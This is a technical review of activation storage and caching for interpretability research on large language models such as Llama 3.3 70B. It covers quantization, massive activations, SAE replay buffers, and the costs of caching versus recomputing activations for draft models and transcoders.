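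Quantizing the model's weights is more drastic than rounding stored activations, because it introduces errors in every layer that carry into later layers, while rounding a stored activation affects only that copy. Quantized weights do make recomputing activations more practical, since the weights of Llama 3.3 70B take about 35 GB in a 4-bit format and fit on one GPU.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran a frozen SAE on the same text before and after rounding the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. With 8-bit weights, 98.3% of Pythia's active features and 99.1% of Gemma's still correlated above 0.9 with the originals. These shares fell to 62.4% and 51.3% with 6-bit weights, and to 14.5% and 12.4% with 4-bit weights. Yeung used the same threshold in the frozen test, and nearly every feature met it with standardized and rotated 4-bit storage. The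 models differ, but the contrast suggests that when memory or disk space is short, rounding the stored activations is safer than rounding the weights.

Features that never became strongly active were the most likely to be lost in Duan's tests. On Gemma with 6-bit weights, 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% of those in the quarter with the highest.

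Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), may not reveal this damage. With 7-bit weights, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 18.7% of its features fell below the threshold. One weakness of this comparison is that Gemma's perplexity was 46 before quantization, even with 2,048 tokens of context. That is unusually high for a model of its size and suggests a problem with the setup, although the feature measurements don't depend on perplexity. Duan also used the simplest rounding method, and the more careful methods that companies use may do less damage.

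Qin (2024) found in *The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* that 8-bit weights with one scale per output channel clearly reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B on eight reasoning tests. Other models, such as Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen2 72B, typically lost less than one percentage point. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B fell even when the activations stayed at 16 bits, so the 8-bit weights must have caused the loss.

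In the first layer of Llama 3 70B, one attention matrix contains weights as large as 93, while the largest weight in the same matrix of Llama 3 8B is 0.05. A weight of 93 requires an int8 scale of 0.73, so every weight below 0.37 that shares the scale rounds to zero. The problem was concentrated in 15 of the model's 560 weight matrices, all in three of the first four layers. Using a separate scale for every 1,024 weights in those matrices restored the accuracy.

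Qin found the same weakness in models that others had fine-tuned from Llama 3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B, which came out later, probably has it too if Meta built it from the same base weights. A researcher who loads an 8-bit version to save memory should find out how the software handles these matrices, because errors in the first few layers affect the activations recorded in every later layer. If the quantized version is the one people use, however, its activations may be the right ones to study.

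### Very large activations in 70-billion-parameter models

Besides outlier channels, large models have a few values so extreme that they can make standardization fail. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call these values massive activations and loosely define them as values above 100 that are also about 1,000 times the median of their layer's residual stream. In Llama 2 70B, some exceeded 15,000. Massive activations occur in fixed channels but on very few tokens, unlike the large values in outlier channels, which occur on many. In the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, none of the outlier channels contained massive activations.

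In Llama 2 70B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 9, on the first token of the text and on some punctuation marks, numbers and short words such as "of". In most models they then stay nearly constant until the last few layers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this to the residual stream, which carries them from layer to layer. A researcher who saves the output of a middle layer will therefore almost certainly record them.

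A value of 15,000 fits in fp16, but an int4 vector with a single scale would need a scale of about 2,140 to represent it, and every value below 1,070 on that token would become zero. With int8, the cutoff is 59. Using one scale for a whole layer would be much worse, because a single massive activation would turn small values into zeros on every token. Chen and colleagues measured a peak of about 22,000 in Qwen2.5 32B. With one int8 scale for the layer, values below 87 would become zero, and about 99% of the values in the layer they examined were below 13.

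Standardizing doesn't completely fix this. Suppose a channel has a value of 15,000 on one token in 2,000 and values around 1 on the rest. Its mean is about 8.5 and its standard deviation about 335, so after standardizing, the ordinary values are around −0.02 and int4 rounds them to zero. The massive value becomes about 45, which requires a scale of 6.4, so nearly all the other values on its token also round to zero. A program could avoid both problems by excluding massive activations when it calculates the mean and standard deviation, and storing them separately in 16 bits. Yeung's experiments didn't include this combination.

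The program shouldn't set these values to zero if anyone plans to resume the forward pass from the saved layer. When Sun and colleagues did this in Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing the values with their averages made almost no difference, so the program could store those averages as constants.

The first token's vector is often the easiest to handle. Llama's tokenizer normally begins every text with the same marker, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its activations are the same in every text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) confirmed this on eight prompts with Llama 3.2 3B. In the middle layers, the marker's vector had a length of about 593, roughly 14 times that of later tokens. Repeated copies of this vector are of no use for training an SAE, and a project that needs it to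 resume the forward pass can store it once.

The size of the other activations in Llama 3.3 70B is less clear. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of only 30 to 40 for Llama 3 8B. The results would be consistent if the second measurement left out the first token. A researcher can settle the question by running a few thousand texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recording the largest value in each channel, with and without the first token.

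Testing a 4-bit format on the model itself is also affordable. Yeung's calibration requires four extra SAE training runs: one on identical bytes, two with new seeds, and one with a millionth of the values changed. For one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for 20 million tokens take up 328 GB in bf16 and cost about $5 to compute at the index price used earlier. Training an SAE with 131,072 features on 33 million tokens would take about 13 minutes on one H100 at the speed estimated earlier. Because the floor rises with training, a short test like this can rule out a bad format but can't guarantee that a good one will still work over billions of tokens.

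## Controlled experiments on how many activations need to be kept

Rounding bf16 activations to 4 bits cuts their storage to a quarter. Keeping fewer activations can save much more, because an SAE can train on the same ones repeatedly. In the largest test of this, reported in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using text from the web.

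### Replaying a small buffer

Each SAE trained on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. Some runs used each activation once, and the others made 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 passes over a smaller stored set, which the paper calls a buffer. With four dictionary sizes, from 16,000 (16k) to 128,000 (128k) features, there were 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 runs. All used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of features kept vary between tokens, here with an average of 32 per token.

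The main measure was explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

EV = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

As before, h is an activation and ĥ its reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. An EV of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Koriagin and colleagues measured EV on a million tokens that were not used to train any of the SAEs.

Very small buffers did badly. With a budget of 128 million activations and a 32k dictionary, 128 passes over a million activations gave an EV of 0.587, compared with 0.661 when every activation was new. EV rose quickly as the buffer grew, then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as on this plateau if its EV is within 0.005 of the best for the same dictionary and budget. For comparison, doubling the dictionary size at the largest budget raised the best EV by 0.017 to 0.028.

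The table lists the smallest buffer that met this tolerance and how much less storage it needs than saving a new activation for every one used in training.

| Dictionary | Budget 128 million | Budget 640 million | Budget 1.28 billion | Best EV at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8 million (16×) | 20 million (32×) | 20 million (64×) | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16 million (8×) | 40 million (16×) | 40 million (32×) | 0.681 |
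| 64k | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 80 million (16×) | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16 million (8×) | 80 million (8×) | 160 million (8×) | 0.720 |

The paper's claim that replay cuts storage by 8 to 64 times comes from these numbers. Its main table looks less favourable, with several entries of 4–8×, because it gives an interval for each setting. Each interval runs from the smallest buffer that met the tolerance to the next size tested, which is twice as large. At the largest budget, the interval is 20 to 40 million activations for the 16k dictionary and 160 to 320 million for the 128k dictionary. Using the upper ends would halve every saving, to between 4 and 32 times.

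The lower ends are a fair basis for the claim, since those buffers met the tolerance. But Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting only once, so it is unknown how much EV varies with the random seed. A cautious researcher could use the upper end as a safety margin.

The savings also depend on the tolerance. At a budget of 640 million, tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubles the buffer needed for every dictionary except the 64k one, and the saving for the 128k dictionary falls to 4×. Loosening it to 0.01 reduces the buffer needed for the 128k dictionary to 40 million activations, a saving of 16×.

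### How much a repeated activation is worth

To predict the effect of replay, Koriagin and colleagues convert a buffer and a number of passes into an equivalent number of new activations:

N_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − exp(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique activations in the buffer, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so R = 31 for 32 passes. R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R is much smaller than R*, a repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation. When R equals R*, repeats are worth on average 63% as much as new activations. N_eff never exceeds U · (1 + R*), however many passes the SAE makes.

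The formula comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who used it for language models that train repeatedly on the same text. They found an R* of about 15. For SAEs, the best fit was

R* = 103.3 · D^(−0.526)

where D is the dictionary size, apparently in thousands of features. This gives an R* of about 24 for the 16k dictionary, 17 for 32k and 8 for 128k, so larger dictionaries get less out of each repeat.

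Take the 32k dictionary with 40 million unique activations and a budget of 1.28 billion. R is 31 and R* is 16.7, so

N_eff = 40 million × [1 + 16.7 × (1 − exp(−31/16.7))] ≈ 600 million

The 32 passes are therefore equivalent to about 600 million new activations, less than half of the 1.28 billion the SAE trained on. This reduces EV only slightly because reconstruction improves very slowly at that point. The fitted law for EV predicts a loss of about 0.006, just over the tolerance, which would call for a buffer of 80 million activations instead, but the measured loss was below 0.005. The law gives a buffer one step larger than the experiments required in six of the twelve combinations of dictionary and budget, and the same size in the other six.

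Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, point out that formulas of this kind can't describe repetition that makes a model worse than a single pass would, because N_eff is always at least U. In their experiments on language models, repetition did this harm in about a quarter of the runs they could check. The SAE results show no sign of such harm near the plateau. With the 16k dictionary, a buffer of 20 million activations met the tolerance after both 32 and 64 passes, and the best EV was almost the same at the two budgets.

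Chai and Xiong also found that repeating each piece of a dataset before moving to the next gave much worse language models than making the same number of passes over the whole dataset. If SAEs behave similarly, a researcher with little disk space would do better to keep one buffer for the whole run and shuffle it than to load a few million activations, train on them 32 times, delete them and load the next few million.

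### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 32k dictionary in several other settings. EV levelled off in the same way at layers 5 and 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, and near the middle of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a budget of 640 million, ordinary TopK and JumpReLU SAEs reached the plateau at 40 million activations, as BatchTopK did. Python code also needed 40 million, but mathematical text needed 80 million. The required buffer size therefore depends on the text, and a researcher training on an unusual corpus should test a few sizes first.

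EV measures only reconstruction, so Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of the SAEs through SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE quality. The tests didn't all agree with EV:

- A linear probe that used the SAE's features was about equally accurate at every buffer size.
- In the automated interpretability test, a language model writes a description of each feature and then uses it to predict where the feature is active. Scores were high throughout, but for the 32k and 64k dictionaries they came close to their best only at 160 million activations, two to four times the buffer that EV recommends.
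- Feature absorption didn't improve steadily with more unique activations, and in the 32k and 64k dictionaries it tended to get worse.

Absorption happens when a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found no consistent reduction in absorption with more data, so saving more activations is unlikely to fix it.

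### Rare features set the limit

Replay gives an SAE more chances to learn from the examples it has, but it can't supply an example of something that never occurs in the buffer. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens. If tokens were independent, the chance that a buffer of U activations contains no example of it would be

(1 − p)^U ≈ exp(−pU)

If a feature is active on one token in 20 million, a buffer of 40 million activations has a 14% chance of containing no examples of it. On average the buffer contains two, and 32 passes over it would show the SAE each one 32 times. Training on 1.28 billion new activations would show it about 64 different examples. Two examples are probably too few to separate the feature from whatever else those two tokens have in common.

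Tokens aren't independent, which makes the problem worse. A buffer of 40 million activations might come from 40,000 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose a topic appears in one text in 40,000 and takes up 100 tokens of that text. It accounts for one token in 400,000, so by the formula the buffer will almost certainly include it. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 40,000 texts covers the topic.

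According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), bigger SAEs find increasingly rare concepts, and the average training signal for a feature is proportional to how often it is active. This helps to explain why larger dictionaries need larger buffers. At the largest budget in the replay study, the buffer on the plateau doubled each time the dictionary doubled, staying at about 1,250 unique activations per feature. This ratio is approximate because the tested buffers were a factor of two apart.

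Rare features also affect EV the least. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, notes that frequent features dominate the reconstruction error. If a feature is active on one token in a million, losing it lowers EV by at most about 0.000001, even if it explained everything about those tokens. An SAE could lose 5,000 such features and still be within the 0.005 tolerance. The plateau therefore shows that a small buffer is enough for good reconstruction, but it provides little evidence about the rarest features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

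Ghosh and colleagues compared individual features directly, without replay. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 or 50 million, reconstruction was generally very close to the 500-million result. They paired each feature with one from the 500-million run and counted the pair as a match if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The table gives the share of features that matched.

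| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

These shares are hard to interpret because the main comparison has no control for random seed and the amount of training is unclear. Yeung found that changing only the seed leaves most features unmatched, so 29% may be close to what a second SAE trained on all 500 million activations would achieve. According to the paper, each activation was used once and every run had the same number of training steps, but these can't both be true at a fixed batch size of 2,048. If the smaller runs were shorter, some of the gap comes from too little training rather than too little data, and replay might close that part.

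### The same savings at 70 billion parameters

Koriagin and colleagues didn't test any model with more than 8 billion parameters, so applying their results to Llama 3.3 70B is an extrapolation. If a 32k dictionary reached its plateau at the same point, one layer would need 40 million vectors. In bf16 these would take 0.66 TB, compared with 21 TB for 1.28 billion new ones. At the prices used earlier, the smaller store would cost about $11 to compute and $15 a month to keep, and the larger one about $350 to compute and $480 a month to keep. Storing 40 million vectors for each of the 80 layers would take 52 TB, compared with 1.7 PB for 1.28 billion per layer.

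Replay saves forward passes only if the activations are stored. Koriagin and colleagues didn't time their runs, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that generating activations with Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training on them once. At that ratio, 32 passes over a stored buffer would take about a fifteenth as long as training on new activations throughout, not counting the time to read the data.

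A 32k dictionary is small for a model this wide, at four times the width of the stream. At 1,250 activations per feature, a 128k dictionary would need 160 million vectors, or 2.6 TB, and a million-feature dictionary about 1.3 billion, or 21 TB. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. The same ratio gives 20 billion unique activations for that SAE, so replay would only halve the number of activations stored. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the range of the experiments, but they suggest that replay saves the most storage when small dictionaries are trained for a long time.

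The 70-billion-parameter model might also need more data at every dictionary size, because a more capable model may represent more concepts, and the common ones could use up a small dictionary differently. The Qwen3 runs show a plateau in models of three sizes, but the paper doesn't list the buffer size at which each model reached it, so the results can't be extrapolated to 70 billion parameters. A pilot run would settle the question for a particular project. Storing 160 million activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and training on random subsets of 20, 40, 80 and 160 million would cost about $44 in forward passes.

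### Choosing which tokens to keep

A researcher who can store only 40 million vectors could keep the vectors for every token in 40 million tokens of text, or for a random quarter of the tokens in 160 million. The second option draws on four times as many documents, so it is more likely to include rare topics. The extra forward passes cost about $33.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) trains its transcoders with this kind of sampling. The program runs Qwen3-8B on a sequence of text, collects the input and output of the feed-forward block at every layer, and keeps those vectors for 512 random token positions. It mixes them in a buffer of 163,840 positions, which it refills from new text before each training batch. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same buffer would hold 160 vectors per position and take 430 GB in bf16. That fits in the host memory of a DGX H100, so the activations wouldn't need to be written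 to disk, but the model would have to keep running to refill the buffer.

Choosing tokens at random seems to work better than selecting for variety. Ghosh and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly selects the activation farthest from those already chosen. This improved automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. The method also tends to select unusually long vectors. At 5 million activations, the ones it chose were 29% longer on average than the full set, while random selection left the average length unchanged. In a model with massive activations, selecting distant points could fill much of the buffer with them unless the program removes them first.

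### One vector per text

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) notes that a few hundred examples have been enough for linear probes in recent work. Storing one fp32 vector per example at each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B takes 1.3 GB for 500 examples.

In a larger example, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) aimed to detect unsafe responses by learning only what safe ones look like. For each of six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters, they recorded the residual stream at one layer on the last token of the response, for about 206,000 safe examples. At the width of Llama 3.3 70B, these activations would take 6.8 GB per layer in fp32, and the roughly 314,000 unsafe test examples would add 10.3 GB.

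They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on these vectors, making 5 to 20 passes. The vectors provided fewer than 13 unique activations per feature, about a hundredth of the number needed for good reconstruction in the replay study. On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, their two main detectors still averaged about 0.90 and 0.91 on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one. A standard statistical model fitted to the plain activations also averaged 0.90. The result therefore shows that about 200,000 vectors can be enough for a useful detector, but not that the SAE learned good features.

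The main risk of storing only the last token's activations is that other tokens may be more informative. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes on last tokens, then applied them to every token of a text and used the highest score. This method did worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC on truthfulness. The paper notes that probes fitted on all tokens might do better, but it didn't test them.

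Saving the average activation of each text as a second vector is a cheap precaution. A linear probe's score before any nonlinear function is w·h + b, where w is the probe's direction and b a constant. The average score over all tokens therefore equals the score of the average vector:

(1/n) · Σ(w·hᵢ + b) = w·h̄ + b

A researcher can use this one vector to compute any linear probe's average score over a text, even if the probe didn't exist when the activations were saved. Finding the highest score requires the activations for every token.

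Recording one layer instead of all 80 reduces the data by a factor of 80, but the researcher has to know which layer to keep. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes, one for each of six training sets at each of a model's 80 layers, and kept the best probe for each set. Each probe was the difference between two averages, so computing it, like computing a steering vector, needed only running sums. For other kinds of probe, a researcher can save activations from all the layers for a small sample, choose the best one or two layers, and record only those for the full dataset.

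## Timed comparisons of cached and recomputed activations

Interpretability researchers have published very few timed comparisons of caching and recomputation. The best measurements come from engineers who train draft models, small networks that speed up text generation. These networks learn from a large model's residual stream, as many SAEs do.

### How a draft model uses activations

A language model normally runs one forward pass for each new token. In speculative decoding, a draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. When the model serves only a few texts at once, checking four tokens takes about as long as generating one, because the GPU spends most of its time reading weights either way.

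EAGLE-3 is a common design for draft models. The draft has one transformer layer and a matrix that produces next-token scores. For each token, it takes three residual stream vectors (hidden states) from an early, a middle and a late layer of the large model. According to vLLM (2025), the developers of a popular program for running language models, a training example also includes the token IDs, a mask that marks the model's responses, and the large model's output probabilities, which the draft learns to predict.

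The large model's weights stay fixed during this training, so every pass over the data needs the same activations. SGLang's *SpecForge* (2025) announced a training tool with two ways to supply them. Offline mode runs the large model once and saves its activations to disk, while online mode reruns it on every pass. The SGLang team said offline mode needs about 12 TB of disk space for two conversation datasets, but did not name the model. They recommended this mode for reproducibility and reuse, and noted that it needs as few as one GPU because only the draft model has to be in memory.

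Unlike an SAE, a draft model uses attention, so it needs the activations of whole texts in their original order. The program therefore can't save storage by keeping only a random tenth of the tokens.

### Three ways to train a draft for gpt-oss-120b

Park and colleagues compared both SpecForge modes with their own system, TIDE, which takes activations from a model while it serves users. They put the offline cache for Llama 3.3 70B at 13.26 TB. Three bf16 vectors per token take

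3 × 8,192 × 2 = 49,152 bytes

so the cache covers about 270 million tokens. The same division gives about 270 million tokens for the other three models they list, which suggests that they calculated the sizes instead of measuring them.

They reported times for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 100,000 conversations.

| Method | Running the large model | Training the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
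| Cache the activations | 6.16 h | 9.16 h | 15.32 h |
| Recompute them on every pass | 18.48 h | 9.16 h | 27.64 h |
| Reuse them from live serving | none | 9.16 h | 9.16 h |

Recomputing took exactly three times as long as the single run for the cache, which matches three passes over the data. If P is the time for one forward pass over the dataset and T the time to train the draft on it once, then n passes take

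caching: P + n·T

recomputing: n·(P + T)

Here P is 6.16 hours and T is about 3.05 hours. Caching and recomputing take equally long for one pass, but caching reduces the total time by 45% for three passes. For ten passes, caching would take 37 hours and recomputing would take 92.

The exact factor of three and the identical training times suggest that Park and colleagues timed each part once and calculated the totals. If so, the table leaves out any delay from reading the cache. Its totals also apply only if the large model and the draft run one after the other. If they ran at the same time on separate GPUs, recomputing would take about 18.5 hours, only three hours longer than caching, but would use more hardware.

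The time saved by caching may also depend on the GPUs. Park and colleagues trained the draft on four AMD MI250s, but they don't say which GPUs ran the forward passes in this comparison. By their measurements, an H100 is 6.76 times as fast as an MI250 at running gpt-oss-120b but only 2.44 times as fast at training a draft. If all the work in the table ran on MI250s, the same number of H100s would need about 4.7 hours with caching and 6.5 with recomputing, so caching would save 28% of the time instead of 45%.

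Park and colleagues compare their own system with two baselines, so they benefit if both baselines look slow but have little stake in which of the two is faster. Their figure for TIDE needs more caution because it leaves out the forward pass, on the grounds that the model had to run it anyway to answer its users.

TIDE copies the activations of each accepted token to host memory and writes them to shared storage in the background, while the GPU works on the next step. A separate machine trains the draft model on a small batch of this data and then deletes it. For Llama 3.3 70B, the buffer takes 0.55 TB, enough for about 11 million tokens. On all four datasets plotted, the draft model's accuracy was similar to that of one trained offline.

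The storage kept up in their tests. With eight copies of the model writing at once, it accepted 1.47 GB/s, or 184 MB/s each. A copy of gpt-oss-120b on four GPUs generated 6,000 to 7,000 tokens per second and so needed 104 to 121 MB/s. That leaves a margin of 1.5 to 1.8 times. (The paper gives 1.6 to 1.9, because it divides megabytes by mebibytes.)

Filling a cache with a prefill requires more from the storage. At the 22,400 tokens per second estimated earlier for eight H100s, three layers of Llama 3.3 70B produce 1.1 GB/s of activations, about twice the 564 MB/s that a single writer reached on this storage. A program would have to write several files in parallel to keep the GPUs from waiting.

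An interpretability researcher could collect activations from a live service in the same way, without extra forward passes. But the activations would come from whatever text users sent, so the method doesn't suit a study that needs a particular corpus. The researcher would also need access to the company's servers and permission to use the conversations.

### What changes with a dense 70-billion-parameter model

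gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token. Its forward pass is therefore cheap for a model of its size, and caching saves less time than it would with a dense model.

In *SpecForge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of online training on eight H200 GPUs. Each measured speed includes both the large model's forward pass and the draft model's training.

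| Large model | Type | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | dense | 126,600 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mixture of experts, 3 billion weights used per token | 126,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | dense | 20,600 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | mixture of experts, 22 billion weights used per token | 20,200 |

The 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was about as fast as the dense 8-billion-parameter one. The largest model was about as slow as Llama 3.3 70B, even though it uses less than a third as many weights per token. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore slower than the number of weights they use per token would suggest, but still much faster than dense models of the same total size.

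The additional saving from caching on Llama 3.3 70B depends on how long the forward pass takes relative to training the draft. The draft for this model is wider, so training it also takes more compute, but Li and colleagues put the typical draft at only 3 to 5% of the size of the large model. If the forward pass in Park and colleagues' experiment had taken three times as long and the training time had stayed the same, three passes would have taken 28 hours with caching and 65 without, a saving of 57%. With three passes, the saving cannot exceed two thirds, because caching still requires one of the three forward passes.

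The measured speed for Llama 3.3 70B also supports the earlier cost calculations. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and the measured 20,600 tokens per second, which includes training the draft model, is close to the 22,400 assumed for the forward pass alone. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for well-optimised software. At the measured speed, three online passes over 270 million tokens would take 10.9 hours.

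Less efficient software makes recomputation look worse. Li and colleagues compared their tool, SpecForge, with the original EAGLE-3 code, which splits the large model's weights among the GPUs and gathers them again during each forward pass. The original code reached 14,800 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B, and on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model it was ten times slower than SpecForge. Within SpecForge, running the large model with SGLang was up to 6.8 times as fast as with the alternatives, which included the standard Hugging Face code. A researcher who finds recomputation too slow should try faster software for running the model before buying disks.

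For one short project on Llama 3.3 70B, caching is also cheaper. At the index price used earlier, a forward pass over 270 million tokens costs about $73. Storing the 13.26 TB of activations costs $305 a month, or about $10 a day. If training takes three passes over the tokens, caching saves two forward passes, worth $146. The researcher therefore saves money by deleting the cache after a day of training, but storage costs more than recomputing if the cache is kept longer than about two weeks.

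Caching is harder to justify when training makes fewer passes over more text. Li and colleagues trained their published drafts with two passes over 1.4 million conversations, so caching could have saved only one forward pass over the data per model. If the conversations averaged 1,000 tokens, the cache for Llama 3.3 70B would have taken 69 TB.

### Caching every layer of a small model

The most direct comparison in interpretability comes from *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders. These transcoders need two vectors per token from every layer. The largest example is a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer, trained on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B with about 300 million tokens. Training took 17.5 hours on eight H100s.

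The library can compute activations on the fly or read them from a cache. Draye and colleagues measured how fast each method supplied activations and found that reading from the cache was fastest. Creating the cache requires a one-time step of converting the activations and writing them to disk. Draye and colleagues conclude that caching is substantially more efficient once the program reuses the activations several times. They plot the break-even number of reuses for different numbers of parallel workers but don't state it in the text.

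The calculation behind such a plot is simple. Let f be the time to compute the activations on the fly for one pass, r the time to read them from the cache, and G the time for one worker to create the cache. With w workers creating it in parallel, caching is faster when

n > (G/w) / (f − r)

Suppose creating the cache takes twice as long as one pass that computes activations on the fly, and reading the cache takes a fifth as long as that pass. Caching is then faster overall from the third pass with one worker and from the first with four. But the four workers reduce only the elapsed time, not the total GPU-hours, and a fair comparison would let them speed up the on-the-fly method too.

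The large training run seems to have read each activation only about once, since it trained on 307 million tokens and the paper describes a cache of 300 million. Caching would save computation only if later runs used the same data, for example to try other settings.

Faster loading should also save little time in a single run like this. By the paper's formula, this transcoder has about 18 billion weights, nearly 15 times as many as the language model. Even if the GPUs were only a tenth as efficient as in the 70B estimate, the forward passes would take about 40 minutes of the 17.5 hours. The saving could be larger if the library's on-the-fly method is much slower than this estimate.

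To shrink the cache, CLT-Forge rounds activations to int8 and then compresses them losslessly. It compresses each fixed-size chunk separately, so training can load one chunk without unpacking the rest. Each chunk includes its scale factors, one per layer. The researcher can choose LZ4, which is fast, or zstd, which makes smaller files but takes longer to write. Draye and colleagues favour stronger compression because a program writes the cache once and may read it many times.

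They report that compression reduces storage by up to 3.6 times and that it shrank the cache for the Llama run from about 20 TB to 4 TB. These figures don't agree, because 20 to 4 is a factor of five. The starting size is also doubtful. Two bf16 vectors at each of 16 layers take

16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

or 39 TB for 300 million tokens. Dividing that by 3.6 gives 11 TB, which is a safer estimate for anyone planning a similar run.

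Converting the activations to int8 changed them considerably, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. A likely cause is the use of a single scale per layer, which handles very large values poorly. Yeung's standardized int8 format had a much smaller error on GPT-2. Draye and colleagues don't report how the rounding affected the transcoder's features, so we can't assume they achieved their compression ratio without a loss of quality.

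For Llama 3.3 70B, the activations for 300 million tokens would take up 786 TB in bf16, or 218 TB after 3.6-fold compression. The transcoder would be an even bigger obstacle, because it would have about 7 trillion weights if it used 32 features for every coordinate of the residual stream, as in the Llama 3.2 1B run.

### Why NVIDIA and CLT-Forge give opposite advice

NVIDIA supports cached EAGLE-3 training in NeMo, its toolkit for building language models, but discourages it. The page for the cache's file format, *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.eagle3_cache*, calls the method "largely superseded by online training" because running the large model takes few resources compared with reading the cache. The page makes an exception for people who repeatedly retrain a draft model on a fixed dataset.

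The page gives no timings. Its example uses an 8-billion-parameter model. According to a second page, NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.speculative.precompute_eagle3*, the cache for a model of that size takes about 80 MB per 2,048-token sample. The three hidden states take up 50 MB of this in bf16, and most of the rest is the output probabilities, which the program saves for a reduced vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With the full vocabulary, the probabilities alone would take about 0.5 GB per sample.

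Reading a cache is faster than running the model only if the storage can deliver activations faster than the model produces them. The table gives the required reading speed in several cases, with the forward pass running on eight H100s at 40% of their peak. With fewer GPUs, the required reading speed falls in proportion.

| What the researcher caches, in bf16 | Bytes per token | Forward pass, tokens per second | Reading speed needed |
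|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, every layer for a cross-layer transcoder | 131 kB | 1,280,000 | 168 GB/s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA's EAGLE-3 cache | 41 kB | 197,000 | 8.1 GB/s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the same EAGLE-3 format | 66 kB | 22,400 | 1.5 GB/s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one layer | 16 kB | 22,400 | 0.37 GB/s |
| Llama 3.3 70B, every layer for a cross-layer transcoder | 2.62 MB | 22,400 | 59 GB/s |

NVIDIA's advice makes sense for the 8-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's lowest target for shared storage is a read speed of 4 GB/s per server, and eight H100s could recompute the activations twice as fast as that storage could deliver them. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same storage would deliver them nearly three times as fast as the GPUs could recompute them. The results differ because recomputation takes more operations per stored byte in larger models, an effect measured here in time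 instead of money.

By this measure, caching should be hardest to justify for CLT-Forge, because its model is smaller than NVIDIA's example and it keeps 32 vectors per token instead of three. The number of passes must therefore explain most of the disagreement. Draye and colleagues recommend caching activations that will be reused many times, and NVIDIA makes an exception for much the same situation.

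Slow training also helps explain why reading from disk wasn't a problem for CLT-Forge. Its transcoder trained on only about 4,900 tokens per second, so it needed 0.64 GB/s even without compression. A draft model is much smaller and processes its data faster, so its training is more likely to be limited by disk speed.

He and colleagues (2024) fit the same pattern in choosing to recompute activations for Llama 3.1 8B, although they didn't time a cached run. Their reasoning doesn't transfer easily to Llama 3.3 70B. The single A100 that was enough for the 8B model can't hold the 70B model's bf16 weights, while the cache they wanted to avoid would only double, from 2 TB to 4 TB, for the same number of vectors.

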